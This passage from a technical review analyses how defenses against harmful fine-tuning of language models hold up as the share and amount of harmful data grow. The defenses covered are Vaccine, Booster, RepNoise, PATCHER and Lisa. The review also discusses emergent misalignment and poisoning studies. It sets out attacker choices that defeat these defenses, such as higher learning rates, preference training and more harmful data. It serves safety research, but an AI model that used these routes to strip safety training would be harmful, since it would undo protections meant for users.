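By p = 0.2, the Vaccine model's score has risen 14.2 points from its own clean point, and the undefended model's has risen 11.4. The larger rise doesn't show that Vaccine makes a model more sensitive to harmful data, because if two curves end at the same plateau, the one that starts lower has to rise further. In the invented example above, the defended model rises by 80 points and the undefended model by 60, yet the defended model is safer at every dose below the plateau. The Vaccine model also has the lower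 score at all five ratios in the table. With 500 test prompts per score, the 2.8-point difference between the two rises could easily be chance.

The comparison does show that Vaccine's advantage is temporary. Its score barely changes up to 50 harmful examples (p = 0.05), then rises 13.8 points by 200, while the undefended model's score rises 7.4 points over the same range. This fits the Lisa paper, where the two models reach the same plateau.

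The table doesn't show whether this is true, because neither curve has levelled off by p = 0.2. The model with no safety training gives a clue to the height of the plateau, since it averages about 79 from 50 harmful examples onward. In the Lisa paper, the models with and without safety training plateaued only about two points apart. If the same holds here, the undefended model still has almost 20 points to rise.

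The half-rise dose depends heavily on the guessed plateau. With a plateau of 60, the undefended model would reach the halfway score at about 80 examples and the Vaccine model at about 140. With a plateau of 79, both half-rise doses would be above 200 examples, outside the grid. A run on an all-harmful file would have settled the plateau's value.

EWC's curve is flat, so it crosses the others. EWC is worse than the undefended model at p = 0 and 0.01 and better from 0.05 onward. By p = 0.2 it also beats Vaccine, with a harmful score of 50.6 against 56.6, although its accuracy on the sentiment task is 14.4 points lower there. The flat curve is somewhat suspect because the EWC model gave exactly 253 harmful answers out of 500 (a score of 50.6) at every ratio, and again at every file size in another experiment. Its task accuracy varied between runs, so the weights did differ, which would normally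 change a few answers. The EWC runs should be repeated before anyone cites the curve.

### Averages over ratios

Defense papers often reduce each row to its average over the tested ratios, and that average is easy to get wrong. VLGuard's five scores average 52.28, but the printed figure is 60.20. A single misprinted score can't plausibly explain the gap, because it would have to be almost 40 points too low. The printed figure makes VLGuard look seven points worse than no defense, when it is one point better. The same table lists KL's average fine-tune accuracy as 59.08, but its five accuracies are all between 84.6 and 85.8 and average 85.32. The other ten averages are correct.

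Even a correct average depends on the ratios the researchers happened to choose. Vaccine's average lead over the undefended model in the Lisa paper's five-ratio table is 1.4 points. The leads at the five ratios are 8.0, 0.6, −1.1, −1.0 and 0.6, so the clean point supplies all of it. Different averages of the same ten scores give very different results:

| How the five ratios count | Vaccine's average lead |
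|---|---|
| Equally, as in the paper | 1.4 |
| Equally, without the clean point | −0.2 |
| By the area between the two curves from p = 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 99% clean files, 1% files with p = 0.1 | 7.9 |

The last row comes closest to what a provider wants to know about ordinary customers, but it is little help in assessing attackers, who choose their own ratio. Extending the grid also changes the average lead, which is 1.0 over the seven ratios from 0 to 1 in the paper's other table. Adding more ratios on the plateau would bring it closer to zero, and adding more below 250 harmful examples would probably raise it.

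The same change of weights hardly matters for the Vaccine paper, because the defense leads at every ratio. Equal weights and area weights both give an average lead of 6.8 points. Averages are safest when the curves don't cross and the lead is fairly steady, but readers also need them least in those cases. Researchers who want one number should choose the weights before seeing the results and state them.

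### Thresholds and sparse grids

Strictly, a threshold is a dose below which harmful data have no effect. Researchers often use the word for the lowest dose at which they detected an effect, which depends partly on the number of test prompts. In the Vaccine paper, the undefended model's score rises above its value at p = 0 by 1.2 points at p = 0.01, 4.0 at 0.05 and 6.6 at 0.1. With 500 test prompts, a difference has to be about six points to be distinguishable from chance, so the apparent threshold is 10%. With 5,000 prompts and the same scores, two points would be enough, and the apparent threshold would drop to 5%.

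The spacing of the doses matters as much. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) claim that a model's behavior breaks down in a sharp phase transition at about 250 poisoned examples. They trained GPT-2, a small, older language model, to be sycophantic by agreeing with users' false statements. They then had it generate sequences of numbers and fine-tuned a well-behaved copy of GPT-2 on between 100 and 8,000 of them. At 250 sequences, the copy gave sycophantic answers about 94% of the time, a change of more than 50 percentage points, and the rate stayed within about ten points of that at higher doses.

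The doses were 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, so only one of them lies below the supposed transition. A jump at one critical dose and a steep, smooth climb below 250 would produce much the same figure. Vir and Bhatnagar define the breaking point as the smallest tested dose at which sycophancy exceeds the original model's by 5%, so it must be one of the seven doses. Only sycophancy changed sharply. On their other measures, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, the poisoned models got worse gradually, mostly beyond 500 examples.

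A steep but smooth curve can look like a threshold when the tested doses are too far apart. Souly and colleagues fitted a smooth formula to their backdoor experiments. For a file of 1,000 examples, it rises from 10% to 90% of its maximum between about 7 and 28 triggered examples. Testing only 0, 50, 100 and 200 triggered examples would make this look like a sudden and complete failure, but their finer grid showed the rise.

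Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theoretical reason to expect steep curves, at least in training time. They assume that a few directions in the space of a model's weights control its safety, and that training on an unrelated task at first moves the weights at right angles to those directions. The curvature of the training objective then bends the path toward them. Early in training, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time t, and the loss of safe behavior grows with the square of that distance:

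loss of alignment ∝ (t²)² = t⁴

Under this law, in half the time it takes to reach a given level of damage, the model suffers only a sixteenth of that damage. A researcher who tests the model at a few widely spaced times would see little damage in one test and severe damage in the next.

The result applies only partly to ratio sweeps, because it concerns benign fine-tuning and measures how far the model's probabilities move from the safe answers, not a harmful score. Harmful examples probably push directly on the sensitive directions from the first step, in which case the distance would grow in proportion to t and the loss to t², which is less abrupt. The law also gives another reason to distrust a threshold from a sweep in which longer files mean more updates, because training time alone could cause some of the steepness.

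Measurements inside the model can show damage at doses not included in the usual grids. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked the internal directions associated with refusal during fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten synthetic harmful examples. Harmful prompts activated those directions less and less over training as attack success rose.

Researchers can test for a threshold by fitting a smooth curve and one with a kink, then checking whether the kink improves the fit enough to justify its extra parameters. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) did this in a different setting, groups of interacting language models with varying proportions of alignment. A pilot had suggested a jump. In a larger dataset covering 16 languages, adding a kink at the median changed the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalizes parameters, by less than two points for either outcome. Analysts usually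 treat a difference that small as a tie, and the paper concludes that the relationship was gradual. A kink fixed at the median could still miss a threshold elsewhere. In a fine-tuning sweep, the test needs several doses on each side of the suspected kink, which almost no published grid has.

### Mixing experiments on emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated questions. This is a broader failure than lost refusals. In several papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers diluted the bad data with good data to find how much bad data causes the misbehavior, and their results differ.

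*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports damage at the lowest share of bad data. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost much of its technical performance and safety when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. The paper places the limit of tolerable bad data between 10% and 25%, and describes models as catastrophically unreliable once less than half of the data is correct. Because damage was already large at 10%, it must begin at a lower share, and the 10–25% range marks where it becomes severe.

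*Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed the insecure-code dataset from the original emergent-misalignment paper with examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on several mixtures, with three random seeds each. The researchers then asked the models general questions under a system prompt about coding, which resembles the training data. Averaged over all questions, the rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code. On some individual questions the rate peaked at a middle share and then fell, and on others misaligned answers appeared abruptly past some share, so the results don't show a single limit.

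These two patterns are compatible. If each question has its own tipping point and those points are spread across the doses, the average over many questions climbs smoothly. A harmful score is an average of this kind, over hundreds of prompts, so a gradual curve doesn't rule out sharp changes on particular prompts. (With three seeds, some of the odd single-question curves may also be noise.)

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models trained only on misaligned data with models trained on the same data plus unrelated chat. Adding the chat data slightly lowered misalignment for some topics but didn't remove it. The topic of the misaligned data (finance, medicine or sports) affected misalignment far more than the mixing did.

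*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) has the most useful experiment for judging thresholds. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on data that was 1% to 100% harmful and measured how self-interested its answers became compared with a 0% version. When the model reasoned before answering, no dose up to 75% shifted this measure by more than about two points, and a second run at 75% with a different seed gave a similar result. The shift was about 9 points at 90% harmful data and 12 to 14 points at 99% and 100%. The rate of harmful answers to held-out medical questions was at most 2% at doses up to 75% and 4 to 7% from 90% onward.

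With reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuned models drifted steadily as the dose rose, and so did measurements of their internal states. The weights were identical in both tests, so the apparent threshold near 90% comes from how the researchers questioned the model. If they had tested only with reasoning on, they would have concluded that the model resists harmful training until almost all of its data is harmful. Measuring the high doses and the 0% baseline on different server instances is a weakness, but it can't explain a steady trend that appears only with reasoning off.

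| Experiment | Bad data | Share at which misbehavior appeared |
|---|---|---|
| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | Incorrect answers in several domains | Severe at 10%, the lowest share reported as damaging |
| *Conditional misalignment* | Insecure code | Rises steadily on average, with no single threshold |
| *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* | Misaligned text on finance, medicine or sports | Present with and without added chat data |
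| *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reasoning on | Harmful data, 1% to 100% | 90% |
| Same models, reasoning off | Same | Rises steadily with the dose |

The rows differ in model, data and test questions, so the gap between 10% and 90% can't be attributed to any one of these. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that the usual rates depend on a small set of questions, the judge and the cutoff, and can fail to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

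Some models may have no threshold. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It also found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. The share of bad data that makes a model misaligned therefore depends on how long the training lasts. Papers should report a threshold as an interval between two tested doses, and name the model, the number of epochs, the test questions and whether reasoning was on.

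## Where defenses built in before fine-tuning fail

A provider finishes an alignment-stage defense before seeing any customer's file. Ordinary fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce every answer in the file, including the harmful ones, and nothing in the job trains it to keep refusing harmful requests.

The provider therefore controls only the starting point. It can look for weights from which training on harmful examples lowers the loss slowly, but further steps will keep lowering it. If that is all these defenses do, a defended model's harmful score should rise later than an undefended model's but level off at about the same value. The gap between them would grow at first and then shrink to nothing, as it did for the delaying defense in the invented example above. If a sweep ends near the point where the gap is largest, a delay will look like lasting protection.

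The Vaccine paper justifies its low ratios on the grounds that screening would catch higher ones. In the Lisa paper, the same research group argues that any defense that acts only during alignment fails when there is enough harmful data.

### Slowing harmful learning: Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine rests on the idea that harmful fine-tuning breaks refusals by shifting the model's internal representations of harmful questions. At each step of safety training, it therefore applies the worst-case disturbance described earlier to the output h of each attention layer (a part of the network that combines information from different words). With g as the gradient of the safety loss with respect to h, the result is

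shifted h = h + ρ × g / ‖g‖

Vaccine trains the model only on safe answers and prepares it only for shifts in its representations of about the size set by the constant ρ. A long enough fine-tuning run can presumably shift them further. In the sweeps described earlier, Vaccine's lead fell within sampling error at 20% harmful data with 1,000 examples, and at 5% with 5,000.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, added harmful examples to the safety training. Booster minimizes

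f(w) + λ × [h(w) − h(w − α × ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖)]

where w stands for the weights, f is the loss on safe answers and h is now the loss on harmful answers. The second h is the harmful loss after one simulated training step of length α on harmful data, so the bracket measures how much that step would help an attacker. Minimizing it makes the slope shallower. The exact gradient of this objective needs second derivatives, which take too much computation, so the algorithm drops them and computes three ordinary gradients per step. Safety training takes 1.86 hours instead of 0.54.

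The loss measurements show that Booster works by slowing harmful learning. Ordinary safety training raised the loss on harmful answers from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. The Booster model therefore assigned harmful answers a higher probability at the start of fine-tuning than the model with only ordinary safety training did, but its loss on those answers then fell much more slowly.

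The main sweep fine-tunes Llama2-7B on files of 1,000 examples mixed with SST2, for 20 epochs in batches of ten. The harmful scores come from 1,000 test prompts.

| | p = 0 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, undefended | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| Harmful score, Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 |
| Harmful score, RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 55.5 |
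| Harmful score, Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| Accuracy, undefended | 81.5 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| Accuracy, Vaccine | 90.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| Accuracy, RepNoise | 90.3 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Accuracy, Booster | 92.9 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 |

Booster has a large lead at every nonzero ratio and loses almost no accuracy. The lead grows more slowly at the end of the sweep, from 35.1 points at 15% harmful data to 36.2 at 20%. Huang and colleagues call the score's rise with p a "common weakness of the alignment-stage solutions".

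Their experiment on file size tests more harmful examples, up to 250, by lengthening the file while holding the ratio at 10%. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which safety training used 500 safe examples instead of 5,000.

| | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,500 | n = 2,000 | n = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| Undefended | 13.6 | 33.7 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
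| Vaccine | 4.5 | 28.3 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| RepNoise | 13.3 | 32.1 | 58.2 | 68.6 | 73.1 |
| Booster | 3.8 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 33.6 | 50.9 |
| Booster's lead | 9.8 | 25.4 | 43.8 | 40.4 | 24.4 |
| Booster, 500 safe examples | 12.2 | 26.6 | 47.5 | 67.3 | 71.8 |

The undefended model levels off at about 75. Vaccine and RepNoise are within 2.2 points of it by 250 harmful examples, well inside sampling error. Booster's lead peaks at 150 and then shrinks, as the delay account predicts. With less safety training, Booster has nearly reached the plateau by 250. If every method ends at 75, interpolating between the runs shows that half the rise takes roughly 110 harmful examples for the undefended and RepNoise models, 120 for Vaccine and 210 for Booster, so Booster roughly doubles the harmful data an attacker needs.

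The two tables also include files that mix the same number of harmful examples with different amounts of benign data. With 200 harmful examples in a file of 1,000, the undefended model scores 61.7 and the Booster model 25.5. With 200 in a file of 2,000, they score 74.0 and 33.6. Adding film reviews halved the harmful ratio but made both models more harmful, possibly because the longer file takes twice as many updates.

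Some of the smaller leads may not be real. Setting λ or α to zero removes Booster's extra term, so either run should match the undefended model. The undefended model and these two runs scored 27.0, 31.8 and 33.7 on the same task and ratio, a spread of 6.7 points. Vaccine's leads at 10% harmful data and above, and all of RepNoise's leads in the ratio sweep, are smaller than that.

Booster can also fail because of choices the provider makes before it knows the customer's task:

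- On AlpacaEval, an open-ended writing task, Booster scored 36.7 and the undefended model 40.7, a lead within sampling error at p = 0.1. The file had only 70 harmful examples, but training lasted 100 epochs, so the model saw them 7,000 times in total.
- On GSM8K, the undefended score rises from 14.8 to 40.0 between 5% and 20% harmful data, and Booster's from 7.7 to 17.3. In a longer file with 200 harmful examples, Booster (38.5) does no better than Vaccine (36.9), though both beat the undefended model (58.6).
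- With λ at 100 instead of 5, the score was 77.2. With α at 0.5 instead of 0.1, it was 72.4. Both are far worse than no defense.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings differ between tasks, while a provider has to choose one pair of settings for all of them. Their comparison used the same settings for every task, which is the fair way to test the defense.

### Removing what harmful training would use: RepNoise

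Raising the loss on harmful answers during safety training may leave the model's knowledge of them intact, so that fine-tuning can quickly bring it back. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, therefore tried to remove that knowledge from every layer. Their method, RepNoise, minimizes

loss on harmless text + α × noise loss − β × loss on harmful answers

The last term pushes the model away from harmful answers. The noise loss measures how far the internal representations of harmful text are from random noise. If the two distributions were identical, the representations would carry no information about the text that produced them, and later layers would have nothing from which to build a harmful answer. (These α and β are unrelated to Booster's α.)

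RepNoise is also meant to slow the attacker. Rosati and colleagues define a viable defense as one that makes an attacker need more training steps than their resources allow.

The attack fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on only harmful BeaverTails examples (p = 1). The table below shows average harm scores from a classifier, on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models scored 0.05 before the attack. "Adversarial loss" is RepNoise without the noise term.

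| | 1,000 examples, learning rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, learning rate 0.00003 | 1,000 examples, learning rate 0.00008 | 10,000 examples, learning rate 0.00008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Vaccine (ρ = 1) | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Vaccine and the adversarial loss both help against the weakest attack, but they lose nearly all of that advantage when the attacker uses ten times the data or a higher learning rate. RepNoise stays between 0.08 and 0.12, the clearest case of a lower plateau in any of these papers. The model defended with RepNoise could still learn harmless tasks. On five tasks that turn structured data into text, its word overlap with the reference answers was within 0.01 of the undefended model's.

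RepNoise's noise term has to reach the early layers of the network. When the researchers froze the first ten layers during RepNoise training, the attacked model scored 0.73, the same as with no defense. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference to the defense.

One control run makes it doubtful that RepNoise works only by erasing knowledge. A randomly initialized network scored 0.86 after training on the 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate, because it learned to imitate the harmful text. A model that had only lost its harmful knowledge should be able to relearn at least that much, yet the RepNoise model scored 0.12. RepNoise probably also moves the weights to a region where this kind of training makes little progress, which an attacker might overcome with different training settings.

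Rosati and colleagues report that higher learning rates, more data and a thorough search over training settings can still defeat RepNoise. The defense held up when they withheld whole categories of harm from it, such as privacy violations, and then attacked with them (scores of at most 0.14). But those categories all came from BeaverTails, and an attack with harmful data from HEx-PHI could break the defense. They also found signs that harmless training can weaken it. After the model was fine-tuned on one of the five data-to-text tasks, the weakest attack raised the score to 0.27 instead of 0.08.

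RepNoise did much worse in mixed files. In the ratio sweep by Huang and colleagues, its lead over the undefended model was 1.2 points at 5% harmful data, 1.6 at 10%, 3.7 at 15% and 6.2 at 20%. Only the lead at 20% was outside sampling error, and only just. The conditions should have favored RepNoise, because the harmful examples came from BeaverTails, the source it had trained on, and the learning rate was lower than in any of Rosati's attacks.

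Differences in implementation may explain the gap between the two results. Rosati's group warns that RepNoise is sensitive to its settings, and Huang's group describes searching over settings for Vaccine and Lisa but not for RepNoise. Huang's group also safety-trained Llama2-7B themselves, so the starting models differed. Neither paper shows which result a provider should expect.

### Simulating a longer attack: PATCHER

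Booster prepares the model for a single harmful step, whereas a real attack takes thousands. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) extends the simulation to hundreds of steps. PATCHER copies the model, trains the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in its weights, called the attack vector δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimize

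α × safe loss at (w + δ) + (1 − α) × safe loss at w

with α = 0.5, and repeats the whole cycle 15 times.

Reusing one attack vector for 1,000 steps saves computation but weakens the defense somewhat. The attack success rate on AdvBench prompts was 18.2% with this reuse and 8.8% with a new vector every 200 steps.

The PATCHER researchers support the longer simulation with a bound on how far the training gradient can be from the ideal one. For small learning rates η, the relative error is at most about

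η × [M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)]

Here T_train is the number of simulated attack steps and T_test is the number the real attacker takes. M₋ and M₊ describe how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change, and G limits how large the harmful gradient is compared with the safe one. Simulating more steps shrinks the second term, but the provider can't stop the first term from growing with the attacker's steps. This is a reason to expect a larger error when the attacker trains longer or at a higher learning rate, though a larger bound doesn't prove a larger error.

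The experiments support only part of this. PATCHER's lead held steady as the attacker took more steps on a file of fixed size, but it shrank when the attacker raised the learning rate, and it shrank gradually as the file grew.

The ratio sweep uses the setup described earlier (Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1,000 examples), with harmful shares up to 50%. Averaged over the ratios, PATCHER cut the attack success rate by 59.0% on AdvBench, 44.0% on BeaverTails and 48.2% on HEx-PHI. These cuts are relative, so a fall from 50% to 25% counts as 50%. The sweep appears only as a chart, without exact scores for each ratio. At the default 20% harmful data, the cuts were larger (67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8%), so PATCHER's relative advantage must be smaller at some of the other ratios. The researchers report an advantage at every ratio from 5% to 50%. They describe accuracy on GSM8K as preserved and give 29.6% for the defended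 model.

PATCHER's lead depends more clearly on how the attacker trains. The next table shows attack success rates averaged over the three test sets, with the harmful share held at 20%.

| Attack | Undefended | Booster | PATCHER | PATCHER's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, learning rate 0.00001 | 51.1 | 54.9 | 20.9 | 30.2 |
| Learning rate 0.00002 | 57.3 | 58.3 | 44.7 | 12.6 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
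| LoRA (rank 32), learning rate 0.00005 | 67.5 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 6.5 |
| Preference training (β = 0.1), then ordinary | 46.8 | 62.2 | 44.6 | 2.2 |
| Preference training (β = 0.5), then ordinary | 40.7 | 71.3 | 42.1 | −1.4 |

Doubling the learning rate removes more than half of PATCHER's lead. Preference training, which teaches the model to favor a harmful answer over its own refusal, removes nearly all of it. Anyone who downloads the weights can choose the training method, though a customer of a hosted service may not be able to.

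Booster also does poorly in the default row, slightly worse than no defense, although the PATCHER researchers tried 16 settings for it. In its own paper, Booster lowered Llama2-7B's harmful score from 40.0 to 17.3 on GSM8K files with 20% harmful data. The attacker in that test trained a LoRA adaptor, while the attacker here trains every weight of a smaller model.

The choice of judge matters just as much for PATCHER. Its 30-point lead comes from Qwen3-Max, the judge the researchers used for their main results. When four other language models judged answers from the default attack, the lead was only 3.3 to 5.7 points, and the relative cut fell from 59% to about 25%. PATCHER still had the lowest score under every judge, which the researchers take as support for their conclusion. But its score varied by 2.5 to 4.7 points between seeds, so the smaller leads are weak evidence.

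The judges' scores differ mostly on the undefended model, which scored 51.1 with Qwen3-Max and between 13.5 and 21.6 with the other judges. A student labelled 650 answers by hand and agreed with 74% to 81% of Qwen3-Max's harmful verdicts, depending on the test set. The researchers don't break those labels down by method, so the labels can't show which judge is right about the undefended model.

### Combining Vaccine and Booster

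VaccineBooster, which *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* introduced in September 2026, puts Vaccine's shifted representations and Booster's simulated harmful step into one update:

gradient = safety gradient with shifted representations + λ × (harmful gradient now − harmful gradient after the simulated step)

Each update takes about four passes through the model instead of one.

The VaccineBooster researchers tested only one harmful-data ratio, 100%. They attacked Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on 500 harmful examples for one epoch, and tested each model on ten prompts. They had no undefended baseline and no benign task, so they couldn't measure the defense's advantage over ordinary safety training or the models' accuracy on benign tasks.

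All three defended models refused all ten prompts before the attack. Afterwards, the model with VaccineBooster refused two, the one with Vaccine alone three and the one with Booster alone five. VaccineBooster had the lowest harm score from OpenAI's moderation service (0.315, against 0.411 for Vaccine and 0.401 for Booster). In a repeat with the same VaccineBooster configuration, the model refused four prompts. The researchers calculate that the difference between five refusals and two isn't statistically significant, and they present the apparent tradeoff between safer content and firmer refusals as a pattern to test further.

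The Booster half of the combination may have had very little effect. The researchers set λ to 0.001 and tried values up to 0.1, while the Booster paper's default is 5. In that paper, λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 gave harmful scores of 25.6 and 26.0, about the same as the 27.0 with the Booster term switched off. The training settings differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but a weak Booster term would explain why changing λ had no consistent effect on refusals.

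Huang and colleagues had already tested the same combination with stronger settings, a range of file sizes and 1,000 test prompts. With 500 safe examples in the safety training and 10% harmful data, the combination scored 6.0 at 50 harmful examples and 68.7 at 250, while Booster alone scored 12.2 and 71.8. Combining the defenses lowered the score by 3.9 points on average, but the combined model's score still approached the plateau.

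### Evidence for a lower plateau

A sweep shows that a defense lowers the plateau only if the defended curve levels off clearly below the undefended one and stays there as the harmful count grows, until all the fine-tuning data is harmful. The defended model must also still learn the benign task. The attacker should be free to choose the learning rate, and at least one attack should use harmful data from a source the defense didn't train on.

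Booster's experiments ended while its score was still climbing, so they don't show whether or where it levels off. PATCHER's sweep stops at 50% harmful data, and the paper doesn't report scores that would show whether the curve had flattened. VaccineBooster tests only one level of harmful data.

RepNoise comes closest to stopping the rise in harmfulness rather than delaying it. Its harmfulness score barely moved between 1,000 and 10,000 harmful examples, and the model could still learn harmless tasks. The result holds for BeaverTails data and a limited range of learning rates, and RepNoise had almost no advantage when Huang's group tested it on files that mixed harmful and harmless examples. Repeating Rosati's 10,000-example attack on Booster and PATCHER, with the learning rate tuned separately against each defense, would show whether either one does more than delay the rise.

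## Where defenses applied during or after fine-tuning fail

Booster raises the share of harmful data needed to reach a high harmful score, but the score still levels off at about the same height as the undefended model's. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Booster model on files of 1,000 examples with much higher shares of harmful data than Booster's own sweep covered. The score was 40.6 at 30% harmful data and 68.4 at 40%, and it stayed between 75.9 and 77.5 from 50% to 100%. The undefended model in the Booster paper levelled off at about 75.

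Defenses applied during or after fine-tuning work with the customer's actual training file or the damaged weights, so the provider doesn't have to guess the harmful ratio in advance. They could in principle lower the plateau.

### Alternating safety data with the customer's data

Lisa alternates between training on the provider's safety examples and on the customer's file, aiming for weights that keep the sum of the two losses small. Alternating alone provides little protection. With 500 steps on each, it lowered the harmful score by at most 4.2 points. With 100 safety steps for every 900 customer steps, which takes less computation, the score at 10% harmful data was 48.4, against 51.6 with no defense.

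Huang and colleagues traced this weakness to drift. The weights move so far during the 900 customer steps that the 100 safety steps can't bring them back. Lisa therefore adds a penalty to each phase:

safety phase: f(w) + (ρ/2) × ‖w − w_user‖²

customer phase: h(w) + (ρ/2) × ‖w − w_safe‖²

Here w_user and w_safe are the weights at the end of the last customer phase and the last safety phase, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. EWC penalizes distance from one fixed set of weights for the whole run, whereas Lisa updates its reference weights at every switch between phases, so the model can move further from its starting weights and learn the task.

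This design should give a lower plateau. The loss h(w) is an average over the file, so the pull of the harmful examples can't exceed its value at p = 1, and the safety phases push back throughout training. The sweep in the Lisa paper, with 5,000 SST2 examples, fits this prediction. Lisa's harmful score is 34.9 with a clean file, 40.2 at p = 0.1, 43.6 at 0.3, 45.1 at 0.7 and 45.3 at 0.9. The undefended model reaches 51.6 at p = 0.1 and stays near 53. Lisa's score also rises later, taking about 470 harmful examples to get halfway to its plateau, compared with roughly 90 for the undefended model. Lisa's accuracy stays within 2.3 points of the undefended model's at every ratio up to 0.9.

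Most of this protection comes from the penalty, not from the safety data. The table shows Lisa's results with one of its two parts removed.

| | Harmful score, p = 0 | Harmful score, p = 0.3 | Accuracy, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 34.6 | 53.6 | 95.3 |
| Alternation without the penalty | 34.3 | 50.6 | 95.2 |
| Penalty without safety data | 31.4 | 34.1 | 85.0 |
| Lisa | 34.9 | 43.6 | 94.0 |

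The penalty alone keeps the model close to its starting weights, which are safe but not good at the task. The safety phases recover about nine points of accuracy but also raise the harmful score by about nine points. Lisa's plateau is therefore a compromise between safety and accuracy that the provider sets through ρ. On sentiment classification with 10% harmful data, raising ρ from 0.1 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 47.4 to 36.3 and accuracy only from 96.3 to 94.5. On GSM8K, a harder task, Lisa lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy from 22.1 to 17.9 at the default setting.

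### Lisa in other groups' sweeps

Three other papers include Lisa as a baseline, and their results are less uniform. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) used the same task and file size as the Lisa paper but ten times the learning rate. Each cell below gives the undefended model's harmful score, then Lisa's. All four sweeps use Llama2-7B.

| Sweep | Task, n | Learning rate | p = 0 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 |
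|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa paper | SST2, 5,000 | 0.00001 | 34.6, 34.9 | 49.1, 36.6 | 51.6, 40.2 | 52.5, 42.6 |
| Antidote paper | SST2, 5,000 | 0.0001 | 52.3, 53.0 | 76.7, 60.9 | 79.0, 64.8 | 79.4, 68.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | SST2, 1,000 | 0.00001 | 1.3, 0.9 | 21.9, 14.5 | 33.7, 23.7 | 61.7, 39.1 |
| *Antibody* | GSM8K, 1,000 | 0.00001 | 2.1, 1.0 | 10.7, 3.1 | 15.6, 3.8 | 23.9, 5.9 |

At 20% harmful data, Lisa leaves 43% of the undefended model's rise above its clean point in the Lisa paper, 56% in the Antidote paper, 63% in the sweep by Hu and colleagues and 22% in *Antibody*. Lisa helps in all four, but a provider can't tell from one paper whether it will prevent about a third of the rise or about three quarters.

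The lower plateau doesn't appear at the higher learning rate. The Antidote sweep continues to 50% harmful data, where the undefended model scores 80.2 and Lisa 72.1. Between 5% and 50%, the undefended score rises by 3.5 points and Lisa's by 11.2, which cuts Lisa's lead from 15.8 points to 8.1. Lisa might still level off below the undefended model, but it shows no sign of doing so in that range. According to Huang and colleagues, a high learning rate moves the weights too far from the safety-trained model for the penalty to hold them.

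Their file-size test, with the ratio fixed at 20%, is a good example of a low harmful score that means very little. With 1,000 examples, Lisa scored 52.4 and the undefended model 76.9, but Lisa's accuracy on SST2 was 33.7%, worse than guessing. At 3,000 examples its accuracy reached 91.2% and its harmful score jumped to 64.3. The model stayed safer only while it was failing to learn. (In the Lisa paper and in the sweep by Hu and colleagues, Lisa learned the task well from 1,000 examples, so the problem depends on the settings.)

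Lisa also seems to preserve the benefit of an alignment-stage defense that ordinary fine-tuning would erase. With 5,000 examples at 20% harmful data, Vaccine alone gave no benefit, but Vaccine followed by Lisa scored 36.2, compared with 42.6 for Lisa alone. *Antibody* reports a similar result for Booster on SST2 at the same ratio but with 1,000 examples. Booster alone scored 14.3, Lisa alone 22.9 and the two together 2.5. The combination's accuracy was 91.9%, less than a point below the undefended model's.

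### Giving harmful examples less weight

Antibody and the Bayesian Data Scheduler keep every example in the file but change how much each one contributes to the weight updates.

*Antibody* uses the safety-trained model itself to recognize harmful examples. For each prompt x with target answer y, it computes

score = log [ p(y | x) / p(refusal | x) ]

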